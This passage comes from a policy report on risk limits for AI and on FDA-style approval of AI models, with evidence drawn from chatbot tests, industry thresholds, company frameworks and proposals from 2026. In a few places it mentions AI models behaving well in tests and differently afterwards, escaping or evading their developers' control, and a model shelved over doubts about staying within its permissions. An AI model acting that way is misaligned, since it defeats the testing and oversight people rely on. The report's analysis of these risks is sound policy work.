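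### Error rates of current systems

Today's chatbots are still far from the point where the difficulty of proving such a low failure rate would matter. The table compares the results of the emergency tests described earlier with the injector figure.

| System | Emergencies tested | Misses | Miss rate | Multiple of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk breathing problems | 4 of 50 | 8% | 8,000 |
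| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk breathing problems | 8 of 50 | 16% | 16,000 |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk breathing problems | 11 of 50 | 22% | 22,000 |
| ChatGPT Health | Asthma and diabetic emergencies | 33 of 64 | 52% | 52,000 |
| ChatGPT Health | Textbook emergencies | 0 of 128 | Below 2.3%, with 95% confidence | Up to 2,300 |

None of these tests used a random sample of real messages, and the format of the ChatGPT Health test may have affected its results. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 128 responses came from 16 variations on each of eight cases. If the variations on a case tend to succeed or fail together, this is closer to a test of eight emergencies than of 128, and eight successes show only that the miss rate is below about 31%.

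Chatbots can be inconsistent in other areas too. Levy and Perl cite a 2025 article that found that small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Each switch means the model responded wrongly to at least one version of the request.

Very few cases are needed to reject a system with error rates like these. A chatbot that misses 8% of emergencies has a 1.5% chance of getting through 50 random ones without a miss. A more modest standard also takes few cases to demonstrate. If people mishandle 11% of urgent calls and the service wants a chatbot with half that rate, 53 random emergencies without a miss would be enough for 95% confidence that the chatbot meets the target.

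## What limits have been proposed for catastrophic risk from AI?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no higher than one in 100 million. AI companies mostly define which dangerous abilities would make a model too risky to release without extra safeguards, rather than setting a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

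Nobody can measure the risk of extinction by counting past cases, the way a health service can count the emergencies its chatbot misses. People who want a numerical limit on catastrophic risk from AI therefore borrow from industries that already have one.

### The argument from other industries

The argument has three premises:

1. Regulators demand very low failure rates even where a failure would kill only one person.
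2. The more people a failure could kill, the less likely it has to be.
3. Advanced AI could kill a very large number of people, perhaps everyone.

If all three are true, the tolerable probability of an AI catastrophe is lower than the limits for injectors, aircraft and reactors. The comparison has reached the mainstream press, where Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

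Zamalloa-Chion collects risk limits from several fields, including civil engineering and spaceflight. He concludes that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of extinction far above the limits set to protect a single life.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes a similar case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published it as one author's opinion. The author says the highest risk the oil and gas industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, which is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. For AI, the author uses a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

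The essay also describes how some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the probability was higher than three in a million. The survey's lower figure, 5%, is almost 17,000 times Compton's limit.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
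|---|---|---|
| NASA crewed spaceflight | Death of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission |
| Oil and gas plant | One death | About 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US rocket launch | Death of the most endangered member of the public | 1 in 1 million per launch |
| US hospital building | Sudden and widespread structural failure | 1 in 10 million a year |
| First atomic bomb (Compton) | Death of everyone | 3 in 1 million |
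| Advanced AI (Russell) | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

### Russell's figures

Russell explained his limit in a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He starts from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and reasons that the limit for extinction must be 10 to 100 times lower. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The interview also gives three executives' estimates of the probability that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

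These numbers are not quite consistent. A 10% risk is ten million times a limit of one in 100 million, not 100,000 times. Russell's multiples would be right for a risk of about one in 1,000. The executives' estimates also have no stated time period, and "catastrophic harm" need not mean extinction.

His starting point is also uncertain. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports it as one in a million a year, but US regulators allow reactor core damage at a rate of one in 10,000 a year. Starting from the US figure, the same reasoning would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A 10% risk would far exceed any of these limits, so the starting point matters only to someone who thinks the risk from AI is thousands of times lower than these executives do.

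### Risks that people choose

The first premise has exceptions. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing its astronauts, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%. The FDA leans towards approving a memory implant with an 8% risk of serious harm from surgery. In both cases the people who bear the risk have agreed to it and expect something in return.

The US limit on risk to the most endangered member of the public during a rocket launch is about 3,700 times stricter than NASA's limit for its crew. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe are more like bystanders than astronauts, because nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. They stand to gain more from AI than a bystander gains from a rocket launch. That is a reason to accept some risk on their behalf, but it doesn't justify letting the company that profits decide how much.

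### How fast tolerance should fall

Regulators generally agree that bigger disasters should be rarer, but not on how much rarer. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Compton's limit doesn't follow this pattern. His limit on the risk that an atomic bomb would kill everyone was 30 times looser than the limit for a hospital building. He was weighing that risk against the chance that the Nazis would build the bomb first.

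The Dutch nuclear industry has one of the steeper rules. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the highest acceptable probability per year is:

1/100,000 ÷ N²

That gives a limit of one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in ten million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Extending the rule to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about one in 64 billion trillion. Nobody could show that any technology met that limit, and it would be far below the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Koch compares with Russell's one in 100 million. A rule for reactor accidents is therefore of little use in setting a limit for a harm millions of times larger.

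*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this problem. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk look infinite, so a standard risk assessment would forbid any activity that might conceivably kill everyone. The article suggests instead using a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

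ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") works for extinction risk only if somebody first gives extinction a finite weight. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost. Regulators also usually combine ALARP with an upper limit, above which they won't accept a risk whatever it costs to reduce, so they would still need to set that limit as a number.

The argument can be made without the second premise. Many regulators limit each person's risk of death from an activity to one in a million a year. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk equals the probability of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction spread over ten years is about 1% a year, or 10,000 times the individual limit. Even someone who gives no extra weight to large disasters or to future generations could object to that risk.

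### Frequencies and judgments

A maker can estimate an injector's failure rate by testing a sample, but this method can't estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone, because that would be a single event that has never happened. According to the MIRI essay, no historical data exist, and estimates depend largely on arguments about how intelligent minds would behave, which people find more or less convincing. Two experts can look at the same evidence and give estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

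Other industries also set limits for events they have rarely or never seen. Engineers estimate the probability of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite because they understood the physics. AI developers have neither a long record of component failures nor a theory that predicts what a more capable model will do.

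The MIRI essay treats this ignorance as a reason to stop. In a mature industry, it argues, companies don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. The argument doesn't require a precise estimate. Even if the survey's 5% were 1,000 times too high, the true risk would be one in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

This is a strong reply to people who object only that the estimates are imprecise. It's weaker against people who think the whole scenario is implausible. They would say that an estimate from a survey of opinions, even divided by 1,000, isn't evidence of a one in 20,000 risk. But to accept the development of advanced AI under Compton's limit, they would have to be at least 99.9997% sure it won't kill everyone.

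### Fake low probabilities

A strict limit could also lead companies to produce falsely low risk estimates to meet it. Zamalloa-Chion gives this warning about his own survey. He doesn't want AI companies to offer clever arguments that the risk is one in ten billion, and he doesn't want "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

A company could easily calculate a risk well within Russell's limit by treating the steps of an AI takeover as independent. Suppose it divides a takeover into five steps and gives each a probability of one in 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives one in ten billion. But the steps probably aren't independent, since a model that can escape its developer's control may well be able to carry out the other steps.

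The company's reasoning may also be wrong. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000. To support a claim of one in 100 million, the chance of such a mistake would have to be below one in ten million, and hardly any argument about a new technology is that reliable.

Zamalloa-Chion prefers abundant caution to a perfectly calibrated estimate, and also recommends keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This approach avoids rewarding false precision, but it leaves regulators without a clear test for when to reject a system.

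### The costs of waiting

The FDA based its injector figure partly on what makers could achieve without causing shortages. If no AI developer can get the risk of catastrophe below one in 100 million, Russell's limit amounts to a ban. Whether a ban would be too strict depends on what people would lose by waiting.

Suppose advanced AI would save six million lives a year, and waiting would remove a 10% chance that it kills all eight billion people alive. That risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so waiting would be worthwhile even if it took 133 years. A risk of one in 100,000 amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so waiting even a week to remove it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. On these assumptions, the benefits are a good argument against a limit as strict as Russell's, but not for accepting a 10% risk. Counting future generations would justify waiting longer.

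The example assumes that waiting removes the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how delay can raise or lower it. A dangerous model adds some risk every month it is in use, and training each stronger model adds further risk. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but people also use dangerous models for longer. If the monthly risk were the only kind and researchers learned nothing in the extra time, going slower would make a catastrophe more likely.

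In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Three companies racing each other take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that slows them all, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. These results depend on assumed inputs, but even the 4% risk is over 13,000 times what Compton would have accepted.

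The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group from which Gan takes some inputs, describes a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the group's worked example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Two people could agree on these probabilities and still disagree about the cap. One who thinks governments could halt development would call 40% intolerable, while one who thinks they can't might support the cap because the alternative is 75%.

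Zamalloa-Chion thinks halting is a real option, since humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. The MIRI author also favors an international ban, and guesses very roughly that it would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. A massive investment in alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) would, by the same rough guess, cut it by another factor of ten. Together these would reduce a 5% risk to one in 20,000 at best, so even the author's preferred policy wouldn't meet Compton's limit.

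### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds less directly. They want companies to state how much risk is too much, and then work out what level of ability would make a model that risky. They call this level a "capability threshold". Testers can tell whether a model has reached it, and they can do this much more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster.

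Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the annual probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts think ten groups a year attempt one, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. A model that doubled each group's chances would add one in 10,000, exactly the limit. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double a group's chances, and the model's developer tests for that. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards before release.

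The weak point in this estimate is the number of groups trying. With 100 groups instead of ten, the same model would add a risk of one in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. A company that crosses a threshold might have to notify its board or regulator, or run more tests.

They give two reasons to set the threshold anyway. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, also shows whether a company is spending too much on one and too little on another. But a fixed limit gives companies a stronger incentive to underestimate their risk. To make that harder, a company could ask separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack instead of asking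 one person to estimate the total risk.

The effect of a risk limit depends on what it covers as well as its level. US launch regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator would have to decide whether its limit covered one model, one company or the whole industry. If 20 companies each stayed just within a limit of one in 100 million, the industry's total risk could reach one in five million.

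### Margins of safety

Raman and colleagues accept that nobody can set these limits precisely and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They would set a limit where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning one that is more than barely detectable, rather than wait for a "severe" one.

They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of a test's confidence interval. Suppose a company will accept a model that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by up to five percentage points. In a trial, the increase is three points, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to six. Because the upper end exceeds the limit, the company should test more people before concluding that the model is safe enough. The FDA takes a similar approach when it asks injector makers for 95% confidence.

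Because users can often get around safeguards, Raman and colleagues would, for some risks, assess a model as if it had none. They are especially cautious about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a company can't recall the copies the way it can withdraw a model from its own servers. They suggest setting the limit for these models about halfway to the level of a human expert.

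### Comparison with existing models

Many AI developers measure "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Total risk can then rise without any single release looking dangerous. If each model added 10% to the risk from the one before, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

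The FDA's 510(k) route has the same weakness, since each device can be slightly worse than the last. Koessler and colleagues still prefer using marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, because a developer isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. But if each company's baseline includes the models it expects rivals to release, every company can use the others' models to justify its own recklessness.

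### Limits that companies have set

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. The companies could base these thresholds on estimates of risk or on other measures, such as model capabilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most criteria for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are now based on capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, tracks whether a model could significantly help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

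Elon Musk's company xAI did adopt numerical limits. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Neither is a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A rate of 1 in 20 is 5,000 times the injector figure, but most people who get an answer to a restricted question won't build a weapon. Someone who does want to build one, however, can keep asking. If a model answered 1 restricted question in 20 and its answers were independent, a person who asked 20 questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Without an estimate of how many people would try and how much an answer would help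 them, we can't tell from the limit how much risk xAI was accepting.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and says that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. It also criticizes xAI for not reporting whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit. xAI argued that Grok Code Fast 1's honesty results weren't a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for programming, but the honesty limit had no exception for programming models.

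xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still had both limits in December 2025, but the version that took effect on June 30, 2026 (*Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 2026) has neither. The company now promises to apply acceptance criteria with "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures. The old limits measured risk poorly, but an outsider with the test results could have checked whether xAI had met them.

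The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that companies' safety frameworks had become more complete but sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The nonprofit institute urged Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

### The EU Code and other public rules

The change at xAI follows the language of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter calls for developers of the most powerful models to define their own levels of risk, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

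The evaluation group METR turned these requirements into a template for companies, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, "similarly safe or safer models" and when a model might reach a higher risk tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on risk acceptance, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company can follow this process carefully and still accept more risk than the public would.

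California's frontier AI law sets a minimum severity for a catastrophe but no maximum probability. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The same definition covers an incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that causes human extinction, though by the argument from other industries, the two should have very different limits.

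The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Several people who want numerical limits think governments should set them. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He concedes, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that "safe" is harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Levy and Perl want international standards bodies to turn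 publicly agreed failure rates into technical standards.

### Published estimates of remaining risk

A limit is of little use to outsiders unless they know how much risk a company thinks it is taking. In industry, engineers report the "residual risk", the risk that remains after all planned safeguards. As of December 2025, the MIRI author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

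In its June 2026 framework, xAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, but it doesn't give the estimates. The percentages that executives mention in interviews are personal guesses about AI in general. To compare a company's risk with Compton's limit or Russell's, we would need the company's estimate for its own models, the period the estimate covers, and the safeguards the company assumes will work.

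## Would FDA-style approval of AI work without a failure rate?

Approval could work without a fixed failure rate for an AI product with a specific purpose, such as the health chatbot. A regulator could weigh the product's tested benefits and harms against the alternatives, as the FDA does for most high-risk devices. Approving a general-purpose AI model would be much harder, because nobody has reliable tests for the worst harms it might cause.

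### What approval adds without a number

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company has to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator needs the right to see test results, because otherwise it would be guessing, and it needs the power to act on them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made some developers report test results, but it didn't let officials use those results to block a release.

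The biggest change is that the burden of proof moves to the developer. Without an approval system, someone who suspects that the health service's chatbot misses cases of anaphylaxis has to collect enough cases to show it while the chatbot stays in use. An approval system instead requires the developer to show that the chatbot catches these cases before anyone can use it, and unclear evidence keeps it off the market. In the US, enforcement against AI companies often starts with journalists, researchers or whistleblowers who find a problem after release, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) by the AI Now Institute, a research group. The institute adds that large companies can treat the fines as a budget item.

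Approval also leads companies to test more, because a company is usually satisfied with its product before the regulator is and has to keep testing until the regulator agrees. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they earn more from new products than old ones and will soon need approval for their next product. AI developers replace their models often, so they would probably have the same reason to stay on good terms with their regulator.

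Outsiders can learn from the tests too. The AI Now Institute compares AI today to the drug industry before the FDA, when nobody knew much about how drugs worked because companies had little reason to find out. The FDA now publishes much of what companies submit, and its own analysis sometimes contradicts theirs.

The regulator's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26. A regulator that approves an AI model in return for a promise of later research should therefore expect delays, and the research may never be finished.

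Approval without a general failure rate still involves numbers. Before a trial, the FDA and the maker agree on "endpoints", the outcomes by which they will judge the product. *Safe before sale* (2023), from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, gives an invented example of software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. The developer tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 facilities and aims to show 98% accuracy. A 2% failure rate is 2,000 times the injector figure, but it may be acceptable if a missed vein only means a second attempt. The FDA could accept that rate for this device without applying it to any other.

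### Drug, device and aircraft approval as models

People who call for "an FDA for AI" have different parts of the agency in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute starts from the approval of class III devices. It proposes up to two approvals for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A developer would need approval before releasing a model widely. A company that built a high-risk product on the model, such as a tool for allocating doctors' time, might need approval for that product too.

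The steps before the first decision resemble those for a device. The developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and document its data. Outside auditors would test the trained model, and a small number of people might use it under supervision, much as a few patients try a device in a trial. After release, the developer would report incidents and near misses, and the regulator could require the developer to restrict or withdraw a harmful model. The institute places the main decision just before wide release because approval works best when people can identify a risk before it spreads.

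The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring approval before anyone has agreed on the thresholds for passing. At first the regulator would ask for fairly little evidence but a lot of openness, and would learn from each application. It would set fixed thresholds once international standards for the tests existed. Until then, developers wouldn't know how much evidence was enough, and the regulator would find it hard to justify refusing a model unless a test turned up something alarming. In its early years, the system might therefore work more like compulsory disclosure than approval.

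The AI Now Institute studied drug approval instead. It brought together experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI, and sorted the FDA's work into three jobs: approving drugs before sale, monitoring them and enforcing the rules afterwards, and producing information. Many participants decided that AI doesn't need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". The institute thinks approval suits finished products better than foundation models, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. For foundation models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. It would also require developers to document these models well enough for regulators to assess the products built on them.

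Drug approval also requires evidence that the product works. The AI Now Institute says AI policy has neglected this question in favor of preventing harm. If software that ranks job applicants picks employees no better than chance, it has no benefit to weigh against its mistakes, and a regulator could reject it without deciding how many mistakes are too many. If the software does work, the decision is harder than for most drugs, because the employer benefits while rejected applicants bear the errors, whereas a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects.

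The most detailed plan for frontier models borrows mainly from neither drugs nor devices but from aircraft. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of plane. A new federal agency would oversee each large model through five phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ operations normally go further. |
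| Before training | The developer describes the model, predicts its abilities at several points during training, and shows that its safety and security measures are ready. The regulator then authorizes training. |
| Training | The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. |
| Showing compliance | The developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results and decides whether to certify the model. |
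| After deployment | The developer follows the certificate's conditions on use, safety and security. |

The plan starts before training because somebody could steal a finished model before its developer releases it. The developer also has a reason to predict the model's abilities accurately, since underestimating them risks having to pause training and overestimating them means paying for safeguards it doesn't need.

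The list of requirements replaces a single failure rate, but writing that list is itself difficult. *Certified Safe* lists it as one of the plan's five main challenges, along with designing experiments that can show a model meets each requirement, and urges policymakers to start specifying when a model is ready for release.

The cutoff of 10²⁶ operations could also go out of date, because a dangerous model could fall below it as training methods improve. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and by late 2023 a model with seven billion was outperforming it.

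Salvador cites the FAA's safety record as a reason to copy the agency's approach. From 2010 until the plan appeared in 2024, US commercial aviation had two deaths, with more than ten million flights a year. This record is good evidence for approval, but weak evidence for approval without a failure rate, because aviation also has a numerical limit on catastrophic failures.

### Where AI fits approval badly

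Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval work for drugs and devices, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. They take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate either. Several of the conditions hold only weakly for frontier AI.

A drug is a particular molecule, and every patient in a trial takes the same one. A company with access to an AI model can train it further, connect it to other software or remove its safeguards, and any of these changes can affect how dangerous it is. If every such change needed approval, the regulator might face thousands of applications. If none did, a developer could get approval for a version with strict safeguards and then weaken them. Evidence is also harder to combine, because regulators may learn little about one modified version from an accident with another.

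Responsibility is also more spread out for AI than for drugs. A drug has a sponsor, which applies for approval and answers to the FDA. The company that trains an AI model is often different from the one that deploys it. A hospital that adapts a model may make the decisions that matter most for patients, but it lacks the developer's expertise and inside knowledge of the model.

Uncertainty about the harms is a deeper problem. Drug reviewers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and roughly how it progresses. People can name some harms from AI without being able to assign them a probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of. AI developers often rely on "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly look for problems they can imagine. Carpenter and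 Ezell compare red teaming to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

Even without a failure rate, reviewers who weigh benefits against risks need at least a rough estimate of how likely each harm is. They could get one for the health chatbot from a trial, but for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, they would have to rely on expert judgments that could differ widely. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that imagining the end of the world isn't enough to justify the most restrictive response.

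AI risks can also spread to people who never use the product. A national regulator can protect people well when a risk doesn't spread. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused deformities in 20,000 children worldwide, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Because the FDA had refused to approve it, the US had 17 abnormal births, according to *Certified Safe*. Refusing to approve an AI model might not protect Americans in the same way, because if another country allowed a model that helped someone create a pandemic, the disease could still reach the US. Countries would therefore need to coordinate far more closely on AI than they do on drugs.

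Finally, the regulator has to know what companies are doing. It's hard to hide a drug trial with thousands of patients, and insurers seldom pay for treatments that aren't legally on sale. But an AI developer could train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, which cloud providers and regulators can notice. That will help less if training gets cheaper. Inspecting AI companies as closely as banks would also take many people. In May 2022, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners.

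Carpenter and Ezell consider two of these obstacles the greatest. The first is enforcing the rules on testing, development and release. The second, perhaps more important, is that approval depends on large samples and well-defined risks, but AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk.

### Learning from lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out FDA-style approval of AI. The FDA itself began without the power to veto most drugs. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drugs worked.

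AI regulation could develop in a similar way. Governments could begin by making developers register their models, share test results and report incidents. Regulators would learn which tests predict real problems, and could then make approval depend on those tests. Different countries could try different rules. They might not compete to weaken them, since European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation but moved towards it.

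Drug regulators also use substitutes for the outcomes they care about. In cancer trials, they may accept tumor shrinkage as evidence that a drug works instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen might play a similar role for AI. Researchers can check whether patients with smaller tumors live longer, and the link is sometimes weak, but nobody has the data to check how well an AI test predicts a catastrophe.

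Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience has a limit, because the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from. A regulator can learn from a chatbot's mistakes if it watches closely and can stop the chatbot quickly, but it can't use the same method for a risk that might kill millions of people the first time it occurs.

### The case against approval

Opponents of FDA-style approval worry most about delay. The AI Now Institute quotes two of them, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call such approval "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". People can die waiting for a useful product, and these deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which ones the product would have prevented.

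Suppose a medical AI system would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, so delaying it six months for review leads to 600 deaths. Suppose also that one such system in 100 has a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 people, and that the review finds the flaw half the time. On average, the review then prevents 500 deaths, fewer than the delay causes. A three-month review that found flaws as often would still prevent 500 deaths, and the delay would cause 300. The right length for a review depends on these probabilities, so a regulator needs to estimate them even if it never sets a maximum failure rate.

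The regulator can also reduce the harm from delay by letting some people use the product during the review. Dying patients sometimes get experimental drugs this way, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests releasing AI models in stages. Early access works in medicine if a flaw would show up gradually, but it would not help if the first serious failure could affect everyone.

Another objection is that approval protects large companies from competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that a drug trial with several stages can cost tens of millions of dollars, which small companies can't afford. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work partly because the regulator has few companies to watch. The cost matters more for small companies that adapt frontier models than for the developers of those models, who were already spending over $100 million to train one in 2024. The Ada Lovelace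 Institute suggests lighter requirements for companies with few users, which makes sense for a chatbot that might give bad advice, but not for a model that one user could turn into a weapon.

Large companies may also gain influence over the regulator. According to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute, company fees paid for about 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use those fees. An AI regulator would face a further conflict of interest if it had to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products themselves. The lack of a failure rate makes this problem worse, because a company can more easily persuade a friendly official that its product's benefits outweigh the risks than that the product passed a test it failed.

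Critics also argue that a single review before sale works poorly for software. If a developer updates its model every month and each review takes six months, the version that reaches users will be about six versions behind the latest. The FDA lets makers of medical AI get planned changes approved in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its next version will be able to do.

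A regulator could check less before release if it could withdraw a model quickly afterwards. In early 2024 the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX planes until inspectors had checked them, and *Certified Safe* proposes giving an AI regulator a similar power. That power would be of little use for models people have already downloaded.

### Hinton's proposal and the US reviews of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called in October 2026 for an FDA-style approval process in which companies would have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators. Hinton came away slightly more hopeful about Congress, though he noted that the senators who attended were already more worried about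 AI than most. He doesn't expect AI development to stop and doesn't think people should refuse to use it.

According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that getting a new drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. In 2024, *Certified Safe* projected that training a single model would cost a billion dollars by 2027, so testing on that scale could double the cost of a frontier model. Hinton guesses that the situation could become much worse in a year or two. The FDA's system took decades to develop, so an AI regulator that started now would have to make its first decisions with poor tests.

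OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions, as 凤凰网 also reported. So companies can hold back a risky model without a regulator, but a company under more pressure from rivals might release a model with the same test results.

The US government has been reviewing frontier models less formally. President Trump's June 2026 order disclaimed any licensing requirement and provided for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The FDA gets 45 days just to decide whether an application for a high-risk device is complete enough to review.

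On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

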